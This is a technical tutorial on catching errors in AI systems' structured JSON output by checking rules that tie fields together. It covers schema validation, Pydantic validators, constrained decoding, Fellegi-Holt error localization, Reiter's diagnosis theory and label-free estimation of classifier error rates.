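# Detecting errors from contradictions across the fields of an AI system's structured output

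## Structured outputs and the rules that tie their fields together

Many AI systems return their answers as structured output, which consists of named fields with values instead of free text. A company may use a language model to extract the items, amounts and tax from thousands of invoices, and a hospital or an archive may process discharge letters or photographs the same way. The output for a single document or photograph is called a record, and the values in a record often depend on one another. For example, an invoice's total must equal its subtotal plus tax, and a person's date of death can't be earlier than their date of birth. If a record breaks such a rule, at least one of its values is wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing the correct values.

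Most structured output comes as JSON, a plain-text notation that began on the web and that most programming languages can now read. Here is a record that a model might produce from a short furniture invoice:

```json
{
  "line_items": [
    {"description": "desk lamp", "amount": 60.00},
    {"description": "office chair", "amount": 140.00}
  ],
  "subtotal": 200.00,
  "tax_rate": 0.10,
  "tax": 20.00,
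  "total": 220.00
}
```

Three equations connect the six numbers. The two amounts add up to the subtotal (60 + 140 = 200), the subtotal times the tax rate gives the tax (200 × 0.10 = 20), and the subtotal plus the tax gives the total (200 + 20 = 220). Each equation is a cross-field rule, a statement about two or more fields that every true record must satisfy. A contradiction is a set of values in one record that breaks such a rule.

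### Three levels of checking

Suppose the model swaps two digits and writes the total as 202.00. Whether anything catches this depends on how far the checking goes.

The most basic check is whether the output parses, meaning a program can read it as JSON. This check catches a missing bracket but not a wrong digit.

The next check is schema validation. A schema specifies which fields a record must have, what type of value goes in each, and which values a field allows. The usual language for writing one is JSON Schema, now a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) defines it as a format for "describing the structure of JSON data". An invoice with no tax field fails schema validation, and so does one whose total is the word "unknown". The faulty record passes, however, because 202.00 is a valid number.

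The swap shows up only at the third level, where the fields have to agree with each other, because 200 + 20 is not 202. JSON Schema's *What is a schema?* explains that a schema is data and cannot contain arbitrary code, so it cannot express some relationships between data elements. A complex format will therefore probably need two phases of validation, a structural one and then a semantic one written in an ordinary programming language.

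A failure at one level can hide failures at the next. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, put a schema in the prompt of nine OpenAI and Anthropic models and collected 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 failed validation. The most common fault was that the model had wrapped its JSON in the marks that set off a block of code, which a strict parser rejects. When Verma stripped the marks from 681 such outputs, only 48% fit the schema. The others had a second fault, mostly a text over the length limit, that was missing from the parser's error message.

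A record can also pass all three levels and be wrong. If the invoice was for a desk clamp and the model wrote "desk lamp", every equation still holds. A mistake that breaks no rule is a coherent error.

### Kinds of cross-field rule

The invoice's rules are all arithmetic. Other records call for other kinds.

| Kind | Example of a rule | Values that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | A face is not both clean-shaven and bearded | clean-shaven: yes; beard: yes |
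| Implication | A delivered order has a delivery date | status: delivered; delivery date: none |
| Exactly one of a set | A person is a child, a teenager or an adult | child: no; teenager: no; adult: no |
| Arithmetic equality | Tax is subtotal times tax rate, to within half a cent | subtotal: 200.00; rate: 0.10; tax: 2.00 |
| Order in time | Birth comes no later than death | born: 1931; died: 1913 |
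| Hierarchy | A species fixes its family | species: *Quercus robur*; family: Rosaceae |

An implication, "if A then B", fails only when A is true and B is false. The rule in the table therefore allows an order still in the warehouse to have a delivery date, and forbidding that case requires the reverse rule as well. An "exactly one" rule combines mutual exclusion between every pair in the set with the requirement that at least one member is true, so it fails when more than one is true or when none is.

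A taxonomic hierarchy is a set of one-way implications, one per species. If the species is *Quercus robur*, the English oak, the family must be Fagaceae. The family doesn't determine the species, because Fagaceae also contains the beeches and hundreds of other oaks. A model that mistakes one oak for another therefore still produces a record whose fields agree.

Arithmetic checks need a tolerance, and its size should depend on how the numbers were rounded. Rounding to the nearest cent changes a figure by at most half a cent, so if the supplier computes tax once, on the subtotal, a tolerance of half a cent is enough. If the supplier rounds the tax on each line and then adds the results, the discrepancy can reach half a cent per line, or 20 cents on a forty-line invoice. A 20-cent tolerance also lets through a misread final digit. Most programming languages store decimals in binary by default,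 so 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, and a test for strict equality would reject correct records. An exact decimal type avoids this.

A hard rule, such as "birth precedes death", holds for every true record. A soft rule holds for nearly all of them but has real exceptions. "Diagnosis comes before treatment" is soft, because doctors sometimes treat a suspected infection before the laboratory confirms it. The invoice's tax equation looks hard but fails when one item is tax-exempt. People who write "must" in a specification have often seen only the ordinary cases. Even the addition rule is hard only for invoices that the supplier added up correctly. If a paper invoice has a wrong total and the model's job is to copy it, a faithful record breaks the rule. Whether a rule is hard therefore depends on which records it has to cover and what counts as true for them.

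### Rules in a schema and rules in code

JSON Schema can express some rules between fields, as well as list the fields and their types. The simplest keyword for this, `dependentRequired`, makes one field compulsory when another is present. JSON Schema's *Applying Subschemas Conditionally* gives the example of a customer record in which a credit card number requires a billing address, though an address does not require a card number. When a requirement depends on a field's value, the keywords `if`, `then` and `else` apply. The same guide uses them to require a postal code of five digits, with an optional four more, when the country is the United States, and one of alternating letters and digits when it is Canada.

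In these conditionals, a missing country satisfies the `if`, because there is no value that could fail it. The validator then rejects a Canadian postal code as a malformed American one. Requiring the field inside the `if` prevents this.

In principle, a schema can use such conditionals to express mutual exclusion, implication and hierarchy. A species table would need one conditional per family, each listing that family's species. To require exactly one of a set, a schema can use `oneOf`, which accepts a value only if it fits exactly one of several schemas, according to Mintlify's copy of the specification.

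Standard JSON Schema cannot check sums or compare two numbers in a record. On a question site for programmers, Meems, in *JSON schema maximize value based on other property*, wanted to ensure that a farm's grassland never exceeded the farm's total area. The reply was that a schema cannot use a number from the record as a limit. json-everything documents an extension that lets a keyword take its value from elsewhere in the data. This would work for the farm but not for the invoice, where the value to compare against is a sum that the record does not contain.

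That leaves code. Pydantic, a widely used validation library for the programming language Python, lets a developer describe a record as a class and attach functions to it. For the invoice:

```python
from decimal import Decimal
from pydantic import BaseModel, model_validator

class LineItem(BaseModel):
    description: str
    amount: Decimal

class Invoice(BaseModel):
    line_items: list[LineItem]
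    subtotal: Decimal
    tax_rate: Decimal
    tax: Decimal
    total: Decimal

    @model_validator(mode="after")
    def amounts_agree(self):
        broken = []
        if sum(i.amount for i in self.line_items) != self.subtotal:
            broken.append("line items do not add up to subtotal")
        if abs(self.subtotal * self.tax_rate - self.tax) > Decimal("0.005"):
            broken.append("tax is not subtotal times rate")
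        if self.subtotal + self.tax != self.total:
            broken.append("subtotal plus tax is not total")
        if broken:
            raise ValueError("; ".join(broken))
        return self
```

The upper part is the schema, and the function at the bottom holds the cross-field rules. The word "after" tells Pydantic to run the function once all the fields have passed their own checks. Pydantic's *Validators* uses the same construction to check that two password fields match. The invoice version collects all the broken rules before it raises an error, because stopping at the first would lose information about which field is wrong. Developers can also write such rules as Python `assert` statements, but Python skips those without warning when it runs in optimized mode.

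Verma's records had four checks of this kind. The main entity had to appear in the list of entities, two counts had to agree with what they counted, and a verbal confidence label had to fit the numeric confidence. Verma writes that Pydantic's whole-record validators have no counterpart in JSON Schema. That seems right for the membership check. It is less clear for the confidence label, because JSON Schema could express that rule with a numeric minimum in an `if` and a fixed label in a `then`. Pydantic does not generate such conditionals, and dottxt's *Conditional requirements* advises developers to write them by hand.

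None of the 1,126 failures had a broken cross-field rule as its main category. This is weak evidence that models rarely contradict themselves, because the four rules were easy, the prompt spelled them out in the field descriptions, and a record with any invalid field never reached the whole-record check.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word fragment or a bracket, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model blocks every token that would break the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what. After each token, the software uses the grammar to determine which tokens are legal next and sets the probability of all others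 to zero. For example, an opening brace is legal at the start of a record but not halfway through a field name. On OpenAI's own test with complicated schemas, training alone brought its model at the time to 93% conformity, and adding constrained decoding raised that to 100%.

This guarantees the form of the output, with a few exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists refusals, answers that hit the length limit, and values capitalized differently from the permitted ones. It doesn't guarantee that the content is correct. The swapped total of 202.00, for example, consists entirely of legal tokens, and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* says that the output "can still contain mistakes".

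The guarantee also doesn't cover everything a schema can express. OpenAI and Anthropic each accept a subset of JSON Schema, and neither company's list of supported features includes the conditional keywords. Anthropic also doesn't support minimum or maximum values for numbers. Other decoders enforce more of the schema. For example, constrained decoding software from the company dottxt enforces `dependentRequired` while the model is writing. In dottxt's *Field dependencies*, a business record with a VAT number must also include a company name and a billing country.

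More enforcement can make errors harder to detect. Google's *Structured outputs* has an example in which a model classifies a message and returns one of two objects, either the reason and type of spam or a summary and a safety mark. This design steers the model to a single verdict. The model can still pick the wrong one, but it can no longer return a record with both verdicts, which would have revealed the confusion. Similarly, if a decoder forced every total to equal subtotal plus tax, invoices would add up even when the model had misread the subtotal. This is a reason for letting the model fill in redundant fields freely and comparing them afterwards.

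### What the check needs, and how to score it

Checking for contradictions is label-free, meaning it needs no known correct answers for the items being checked. Someone who knows the domain must still write down the rules, such as that tax is calculated from the subtotal or that English oaks belong to Fagaceae. Each rule applies to every record of its type, so writing rules takes less work than compiling an answer key.

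Comparing repeated outputs is a different label-free check, and the two are easy to confuse because people call both "consistency". University of Maryland's *Correct and consistent extraction*, a course page for students who use language models, lists them as separate approaches. One is to run the extraction several times and compare the results, and the other is to look for redundant information inside the data, such as a total column that should equal the sum of other columns. The two checks can give opposite results. If five runs on the same invoice all return 202.00, the runs agree, but each record contradicts itself. If three runs return "desk lamp" and two return "desk clamp", the runs disagree, but no record contradicts itself.

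A record that breaks at least one rule gets a flag. Flag precision is the share of flagged records that contain an error, and flag recall is the share of records with an error that get a flag. Both measures count records rather than fields, so an invoice with three wrong values counts once.

Precision depends heavily on how rare errors are. Write $e$ for the share of records that contain an error, $r$ for flag recall, and $x$ for the share of error-free records that break a rule anyway, as legitimate exceptions. Then

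$$\text{flag precision} = \frac{e\,r}{e\,r + (1-e)\,x}$$

Suppose 200 of 10,000 invoices contain an error, and a soft rule catches half of the errors but has exceptions in 1% of correct invoices. It flags 100 faulty records and 98 correct ones, so its precision is about 51%. Nearly half of the records a reviewer checks are therefore correct, even though the rule holds for 99% of correct invoices. With hard rules only, $x$ is zero and precision is 100%, but recall can still take any value, because it depends on whether the model's mistakes fall in fields that some rule connects. Flagging records requires no labels, but measuring precision or recall directly requires an answer key for at least a sample of the records. A team with only the rules would see 198 flags and could not tell from that number alone whether 200 or 2,000 of its invoices were wrong.

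## What a contradiction proves and which field is to blame

A broken hard rule proves that at least one value in the record is wrong, because a hard rule holds for every record whose values are all right. At least one error must be in a field that the rule mentions, because the rule would hold if all of those fields were right, whatever the others contained.

Satisfying every rule doesn't prove that a record is true, because false records can satisfy the rules too, and there are usually far more of them. If an invoice has two items and a subtotal of 200.00, there are 19,999 ways to divide the subtotal into two positive amounts in whole cents, and only one matches the invoice.

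Soft rules have exceptions, so breaking one is only evidence of an error.

### A lower bound on the number of wrong fields

Sometimes hard rules prove that more than one field is wrong. Call a set of fields a repair set if changing them, and leaving all the other fields alone, can satisfy every rule. The fields that are really wrong always form a repair set, because putting in their true values gives the true record. The smallest repair set therefore can't be larger than the set of wrong fields:

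$$\text{size of the smallest repair set} \;\le\; \text{number of wrong fields}$$

Suppose an order record has a delivery date before its dispatch date and a total that is not the sum of its items. The record breaks two rules that have no field in common, so changing one field cannot repair both, and at least two fields are wrong. If two broken rules share a field, changing that field may repair both.

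The bound can be far below the true number of errors. If a model copies the wrong invoice perfectly, every field may be wrong while the smallest repair set is empty. Still, the bound can be computed without labels, and summing it over all records gives a minimum number of errors for the dataset.

### Which errors break a rule

Engineers who send data over noisy lines deliberately encode it so that errors can produce contradictions. An error-detecting code allows only some strings of symbols, so a receiver who gets a forbidden string knows that something changed on the way. The simplest code adds one bit to each block to make the number of ones even. A single flipped bit makes the number odd, which the receiver notices, but a second flip makes it even again and the receiver misses the error.

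If any two allowed strings differ in at least $d$ positions, the receiver can detect up to $d-1$ errors, because that many changes can't turn one allowed string into another. The receiver corrects errors by picking the nearest allowed string, which is guaranteed to work only for up to $(d-1)/2$ errors, rounded down.

The records that satisfy all the rules correspond to the allowed strings. For the six numbers on the furniture invoice (two items, subtotal, tax rate, tax and total), $d$ is 2. Changing any one of them breaks an equation, but adding 10 to one item and subtracting 10 from the other does not. The rules detect an error in any one number, but they don't always identify which number is wrong. Including the item descriptions reduces $d$ to 1, since replacing "desk lamp" with "desk clamp" breaks no rule. A code designer would space the allowed strings further apart, but the rules for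 a record come from accounting or botany, and nobody chose them to catch a model's mistakes.

For a single field, the chance that an error escapes is easy to calculate if the error is random. Suppose field $i$ has $n_i$ possible values, all the other fields are right, and $c_i$ of the wrong values for field $i$ would still satisfy every rule. If the error is equally likely to produce any of the $n_i - 1$ wrong values, then

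$$\Pr(\text{error in field } i \text{ escapes}) = \frac{c_i}{n_i - 1}$$

Suppose a plant record has a species field that allows 50 species, eight of them in the oak family, Fagaceae. If the plant is an English oak and the model picks a wrong species at random, seven of the 49 wrong choices are consistent with the family field, so the error goes undetected one time in seven. An error in the family field is always detected, because only one family fits the species. A field that appears in no rule has $c_i = n_i - 1$, so its errors always go undetected.

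Real errors aren't random, which limits the formula. A model that misidentifies an English oak will usually choose another oak rather than a palm. If 90% of its species errors stay within the family, 90% of them escape detection, compared with the 14% the formula gives. The accurate version replaces the count $c_i$ with the total probability that the model gives one of the compatible wrong values. Measuring that probability requires labeled examples of the model's mistakes. The simple formula is still useful for finding fields that the rules barely check.

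### Tracing the error on an invoice

Suppose a model extracts only three numbers from a receipt: a subtotal of 200, a tax of 40 and a total of 420. The subtotal and tax add up to 240, so something is wrong. Changing the total to 240, the tax to 220 or the subtotal to 380 would remove the contradiction, and the equation gives no reason to prefer one of these changes.

More fields can make it possible to tell which one is wrong. Suppose the full invoice has items of 120 and 80, a subtotal of 200, a tax rate of 20% and a tax of 40, and the model again misreads the total of 240 as 420. The only broken equation is still subtotal plus tax equals total, but now only the total can be changed to fix it without breaking another equation.

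| Field changed alone | Value needed to fix the sum | Effect on the other equations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 240 | Both still hold |
| Subtotal | 380 | The items add up to 200, and 20% of 380 is 76 |
| Tax | 220 | 20% of 200 is 40 |

Changing only an item or only the tax rate does not fix the broken equation. The total is therefore the only field that can be changed on its own to repair the record, and the equations give its correct value.

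In the same invoice, an error in an item is harder to locate. If the model reads the first item as 130, the items add up to 210 and no longer match the subtotal. Changing the first item to 120 fixes this, but so does changing the second to 70. The two items appear together in one equation and nowhere else, so we can't tell from the rules which item is wrong.

### Fellegi and Holt's method

Statistical offices have had this problem for decades, because people also contradict themselves on questionnaires. In 1976 Ivan Fellegi of Statistics Canada and Tim Holt of the University of Southampton published a general method for it, which the United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) reprints in full. Their main principle is to change the fewest fields needed to satisfy all the rules. This preserves as much of the original data as possible, and they argued that it is more likely to find the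 fields that are wrong, provided errors are rare.

They wrote every rule as a forbidden combination of values. In one of their examples, a household survey has two rules:

- A person under 15 can't be someone who has ever married.
- A person who isn't currently married can't be the spouse of the head of the household.

One record describes a married person under 15 who is the head's spouse. It breaks only the first rule, which involves age and marital status. Changing the marital status alone can't fix the record, because "single" breaks the second rule and every other status breaks the first.

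The two rules together imply a third, that a person under 15 can't be the head's spouse. The record breaks this one too. Age is the only field in both broken rules, and changing it to 15 or over fixes both violations.

Fellegi and Holt gave a procedure for deriving such implied rules. It combines rules that share a field to eliminate that field, as with marital status here. They proved that repeating the procedure produces all the implied rules needed. With this complete list, error localization becomes a covering problem, because any set of fields that includes at least one field from every broken rule can be changed so that all the rules hold.

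The misread invoice can be solved the same way. Substituting one equation into another gives four more equations, all of them broken:

- items + tax = total
- subtotal × (1 + rate) = total
- items × (1 + rate) = total
- tax + tax ÷ rate = total

In each case the left side comes to 240 and the total is 420. The total is the only field that appears in all four and in the original broken equation.

When several sets tie for the fewest fields, Fellegi and Holt suggested giving each field a weight for its reliability and choosing the set with the lowest product. They added that the weights could replace the count entirely. A short calculation shows when this makes sense. Suppose errors in different fields are independent and field $i$ is wrong with probability $p_i$. Then the probability that the wrong fields are exactly those in the set $S$ is proportional to

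$$\prod_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{1 - p_i}$$

If every field is wrong 2% of the time, each extra field in $S$ makes the set 49 times less likely, so the smallest repair is a good guess. If the model misreads handwritten totals much more often than printed subtotals, the weights should reflect that. In both cases, the calculation assumes that errors in different fields are independent.

Statistics Canada used software built on the method for its 1976 census, and *The application of a systematic method of automatic edit and imputation* (1978) evaluates that use. In a study in the same United Nations volume, García Rubio and Peirats Cuesta of Spain's National Statistical Institute later tested the approach on an invented labour survey with seven coded fields. Only 7,821 of the 202,500 possible combinations of answers satisfied all the rules. The researchers planted random errors in a file of valid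 records and let the software repair it.

| Field | Planted errors | Values the software changed |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1,651 | 232 |
| Employment status | 6,504 | 6,495 |
| Occupation | 1,588 | 1,078 |
| Branch of activity | 6,620 | 1,832 |
| Looking for another job | 1,577 | 1,582 |

Only one rule mentioned age, and it excluded just one combination of age group and occupation, so the software didn't change most of the wrong ages. Even the 232 changes probably overstate what the cross-field rule can detect, because some planted errors were invalid codes that schema validation would catch. Several rules covered employment status, because it determined which later questions a person had to answer. After the repairs, the proportions of people with each employment status matched the original file.

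Branch of activity had a different problem. It was linked mainly to occupation, and when the two disagreed, the software could change either one. Repairing the file brought the distribution of branch of activity no closer to the truth than discarding all the flagged records did. In an earlier run that accidentally left out two rules about which questions to skip, repair gave worse results than discarding records for two of the three fields the study reports. A missing rule can therefore send a repair to the wrong field as well as let errors through.

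### Diagnosis from conflicts

Reiter (1987) developed a similar method for diagnosing faulty machines in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. An engineer knows how a circuit should behave if all its parts work, and observes that it behaves differently. A conflict set is a set of parts that can't all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a set of parts whose failure would explain the observation, with no unnecessary parts in it.

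Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some conflict set with no member in it. He suggested that broken database constraints could also be treated as a diagnosis problem. The theory applies to a record if each field counts as a part and a correct value counts as a working part.

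On the misread invoice, the fields in each of the five broken equations form a conflict set. The total is in all five sets, so the total alone is a diagnosis. Every set also contains at least one of the tax and the tax rate, and changing the tax to 220 and the rate to 110% satisfies all the equations. Fellegi and Holt's method discards this second explanation because it changes two fields instead of one. Reiter's definition keeps it because neither change works without the other. A schema that limits the rate to 100% would exclude it, but some three-field explanations would remain, such as a first item of 270, a subtotal of 350 and a tax of 70.

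Reiter preferred diagnoses with a single fault because parts normally fail independently, which is also why Fellegi and Holt preferred few changes. He also showed that if every current diagnosis predicts whether a measurement will give a certain result, the single-fault diagnoses that remain after the measurement are exactly those that predicted its outcome correctly.

This helps with the three-number receipt. If only the subtotal is wrong, it should be 380. If only the tax or only the total is wrong, the subtotal is 200. If a second reading of the receipt also gives 200, the subtotal is cleared, and if it also gives a tax of 40, only the total can be wrong. But a second reading by the same model is a less independent check than a voltmeter, because the model may repeat its mistake. A new measurement can also introduce diagnoses with several faults. In one of Reiter's examples, a measurement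 rules out all four existing diagnoses, and four new ones with three faults each replace them.

Anyone implementing the theory should use the corrected algorithm. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989), in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, found that Reiter's published procedure can miss diagnoses. It sometimes abandons one branch of its search because a second branch makes it redundant, then deletes the second branch too. They fixed this by letting branches share nodes, and proved that the new version finds every diagnosis.

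### Repairing records without the implied rules

Deriving all the implied rules can be impractical for a long questionnaire. Finding the set of fields to change with the lowest total weight is also NP-hard for coded answers with general rules, so no known method is fast in every large case. Massoli (2026), of Italy's national statistical institute, therefore separates finding a repair from checking it in *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing*. Massoli generates many of the rules directly from the questionnaire's instructions about which question comes next. For each broken rule, the software lists the fields that could affect it. Every valid repair must change at least one field on each list, which gives a lower bound on the total weight of a repair.

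Changing one field from each list isn't always enough. In Massoli's example, a household reports receiving a housing allowance of €1,200 but spending only €1,000 on housing, which breaks the rule that the allowance can't exceed the spending. If the answer "yes, we received an allowance" is changed to "no", that rule no longer applies, but the record now breaks another rule, that a household without an allowance must leave the amount blank. Fellegi and Holt would derive an implied rule to anticipate this. Massoli's software tries a change, rechecks the whole record, and repeats until no rule is broken or it reaches a limit.

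Massoli ran it on 10,158 inconsistent records from a household survey and repaired 10,146. The other 12 lacked information from an outside source, which the software wasn't allowed to fill in. For 469 repairs, the size of the change equalled the lower bound, which proves that no smaller repair exists. The remaining repairs may or may not be the smallest possible.

These figures show that the records became consistent, not that they became correct. About five in six of the changed cells had been blank, and the software filled them with values based on other households' answers. Massoli did not test whether the new values were true. In a second experiment, with artificial records, the checker found every altered record, but only because Massoli had first reversed the alterations it couldn't detect. After those reversals, 2,265 of the 2,500 records chosen for alteration still contained an alteration.

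Fellegi and Holt thought it was better to check the original questionnaire or ask the respondent than to repair the data by computer. The equivalent for a model's output is to look at the document again. A repair method can suggest which fields to check without also supplying their corrected values.

### When the smallest repair is wrong

The smallest repair can be wrong even when no other repair is as small. Suppose the same invoice has items of 120 and 80, a subtotal of 200, a tax rate of 20%, a tax of 40 and a total of 240. The model misreads the rate as 10% and calculates a tax of 20 from it instead of reading the tax off the page, but copies the total correctly as 240. Changing only the total, to 220, would make the fields consistent, but the correct repair changes both the rate and the tax.

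The items still add up to the subtotal, and 10% of 200 is 20. Only the last equation fails, because 200 + 20 is 220, not 240. Changing the total to 220 is the only single-field change that satisfies every rule. The smallest repair therefore replaces a correct total with a wrong one. The lower bound of one error is still valid, because the original record had two, but the repaired record has three errors and is not flagged.

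The method fails here because it counts the wrong rate and the wrong tax as two independent errors, when the first caused the second. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization (2016)* addresses such cases by counting edit operations instead of fields, where one operation can change several fields. If "correct the rate and recalculate the tax" counts as one operation, it ties with changing the total, and weights can break the tie. However, someone has to anticipate which errors occur together. This is difficult with a language model, because the record doesn't show which values the model read and which it calculated.

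### How often an unflagged record is wrong

Passing the rules doesn't prove that a record is right, but it can make an error less likely. Bayes' formula, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the effect. With $e$, $r$ and $x$ again standing for the error rate, the flag recall and the false-alarm rate among error-free records,

$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{e(1-r)}{e(1-r) + (1-e)(1-x)}$$

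The numerator is the share of all records that are wrong and unflagged. The denominator adds the share that are correct and unflagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 invoices, the soft rule left 9,802 unflagged, and 100 of those were wrong. An unflagged invoice therefore has about a 1.0% chance of being wrong, down from 2% before the check.

If all the rules are hard, the result depends only on the error rate and the recall.

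| Records with an error | Recall 10% | Recall 50% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 27.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |

With a recall of 10%, passing the rules is very weak evidence that a record is correct. The table's bottom row also shows that a good check on a poor model can leave more errors among the unflagged records than a weak check on a good model. With soft rules, correct records may break the rules more often than wrong ones do ($x > r$), and then an unflagged record is more likely to be wrong than a record chosen at random. This could happen if the rules describe typical cases and the model tends to replace unusual true values with typical false ones.

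## Estimating error rates from contradictions without labels

The formulas for flag precision and for unflagged records require the error rate and the flag recall. A team without labels doesn't know either one and knows only how many records its rules flagged. Researchers have found ways to estimate the error rate from such counts, but all of them require an assumption about how errors occur together.

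### Agreement between classifiers

The oldest methods use no cross-field rules. They need several classifiers, which are people or programs that sort the same items into categories. In 1979 Dawid and Skene estimated how often individual doctors were wrong by comparing their opinions on the same cases. Their method estimates how common each answer is and how often each classifier mistakes one answer for another. It assumes that, among items with the same true answer, one classifier's error doesn't make another's more likely. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to language models that grade other models' work.

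A yes-or-no question shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose classifiers $i$ and $j$ have error rates $e_i$ and $e_j$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$$

Three classifiers give three such equations with three unknowns. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the items, error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% solve the equations. The estimates improve with more items. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014), which also assumes independent errors, the uncertainty of one key estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabeled items.

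More data doesn't help if the independence assumption is false, and it is easy to get the assumption slightly wrong. Suppose half the true answers are yes, and two classifiers each miss 30% of the yeses but never err on a no. Each is wrong on 15% of all items. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both are wrong on 2.25% of items. But if they err independently among the yeses, both are wrong on 4.5%, because all their errors fall in the same half. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) raises this objection to a formula that Platanios and others based on agreement rates. The paper instead uses the frequencies of all eight possible vote patterns from three classifiers, which contain more information than three agreement rates.

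### Adding rules between categories

Agreement-based methods only compare answers to the same question. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) also uses contradictions between answers to different questions. Its main test used NELL, a Carnegie Mellon project whose classifiers decide whether a noun phrase names a particular kind of thing, such as a bird, a city or a river. One contradiction would be a classifier labeling a phrase as a city while another labels the same phrase as an animal.

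For each category $d$, classifier $j$ gives a probability $p_{j,d}$ that a phrase belongs to it. The method has to infer the true answer $t_d$ for each phrase and the classifier's error rate $e_{j,d}$. If the categories $d$ and $k$ exclude each other, the rule is

$$p_{j,d}\wedge t_k\rightarrow e_{j,d}$$

In words, if the classifier puts a phrase in $d$ and the phrase really belongs to $k$, then the classifier is making an error about $d$. The rule for subsumption, where $d$ contains all of $k$ as "animal" contains "cat", is

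$$\neg p_{j,d}\wedge t_k\rightarrow e_{j,d}$$

Here the classifier errs by saying that something isn't an animal when it is really a cat.

A contradiction between two outputs doesn't by itself show which classifier is wrong. Both rules can identify the classifier because they compare its output with the true answer in the other category. The method infers that true answer using further rules, under which a classifier's output matches the truth exactly when the classifier isn't making an error. These further rules amount to a vote that gives more weight to the more accurate classifiers.

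### Computing with partial truth

The outputs are probabilities and the error rates are fractions, so ordinary true-or-false logic doesn't fit. Platanios and colleagues used probabilistic soft logic, in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1. It redefines the logical operations as

$$P\wedge Q=\max(P+Q-1,\,0),\qquad \neg P=1-P,\qquad P\rightarrow Q=\min(1-P+Q,\,1)$$

With values of exactly 0 or 1, these give the usual results.

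In an illustration by Platanios and colleagues, the method's final truth value for "a sparrow is a bird" is 0.75. Suppose a classifier gives the sparrow a probability of 0.80 of being a fish, and its estimated error rate for fish is currently 0.05. The exclusion rule's conditions have a truth value of 0.80 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.55. The whole rule has a truth value of 1 − 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.50, so it is only half satisfied. Raising the estimated error rate or lowering the truth value for "bird" would satisfy it better. If the classifier had given a probability of 0.10 for fish, the conditions would have a truth value of 0 and the rule would hold completely, so mild contradictions have no effect on the estimate.

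The method applies the rules to every phrase and gives each result a penalty that grows with its distance from full truth. It then looks for the true answers and error rates that minimize the weighted sum of these penalties. Each classifier has one error rate per category, estimated from all the phrases together. The problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The longest run took about 10 minutes on a 2013 laptop.

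### The test on noun phrases

The test used 553,940 noun phrases and six classifiers. In one version the categories were bird, fish, mammal, city, country, lake and river, all mutually exclusive. The other version added a hierarchy, which divided animals into vertebrates and invertebrates, for example. This version is called NELL-11, although the diagram of the hierarchy shows thirteen categories. The researchers compared the estimated error rates with the true ones, which they calculated from labels that the method hadn't used.

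| Method | Seven categories: deviation | Points per classifier | Hierarchy: deviation | Points per classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and rules | 0.152 | 2.5 | 0.180 | 3.0 |
| Best rival | 0.229 | 3.8 | 0.291 | 4.9 |
| Majority vote taken as the truth | 0.238 | 4.0 | 0.303 | 5.1 |
| Agreement rates | 0.260 | 4.3 | 0.350 | 5.8 |

The columns in percentage points assume that the paper's measure of deviation is a sum over the classifiers. The paper calls it a mean absolute deviation but defines it as a sum, and its comparison of the classifiers' estimated and true rankings supports the sum. Two rankings of six classifiers can differ by at most 18 places in total, or 3 on average, and every figure in these two tests is between 3.71 and 12.0, which is too high for a mean. If the error rates follow the same definition, 0.152 is a total, which averages about 2.5 percentage points per classifier.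 That fits the abstract's claim that the estimates are "within a few percent" of the true accuracy, whereas a mean of 0.152 would be 15 points.

The rules' share of the improvement is harder to determine. The method's deviation was 34% lower than the best rival's with the seven categories and 38% lower with the hierarchy. In four tests without rules between categories, the method still beat its best rival by 5% to 25%. These smaller margins suggest that the rules helped, but those tests used different data, so they don't isolate the rules' effect. One NIPS reviewer of *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) could not see why the method worked so well without rules. Another pointed out that the paper has no theoretical results and no tests on artificial data, which could have shown when the method fails.

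### Two explanations for the same votes

Classifier error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% produce the three agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%, but so do error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Error rates aren't identifiable from votes alone, because reversing every true answer and replacing each error rate $e$ with $1-e$ fits the votes equally well.

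Methods that use only votes must therefore assume that most classifiers do better than chance. Platanios and colleagues add a weak rule that each output equals the truth. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses between the two solutions by comparing each with the majority vote.

Rules between categories can sometimes rule out the reversed solution, because reversing the answers breaks them.

| Rule and item | True answers | Reversed answers | Does the rule still hold? |
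|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph is either indoors or outdoors; a photograph of a kitchen | indoors: yes; outdoors: no | indoors: no; outdoors: yes | Yes |
| Nothing is both a city and an animal; the phrase "Tuesday" | city: no; animal: no | city: yes; animal: yes | No |
| Every cat is an animal; the phrase "dog" | cat: no; animal: yes | cat: yes; animal: no | No |

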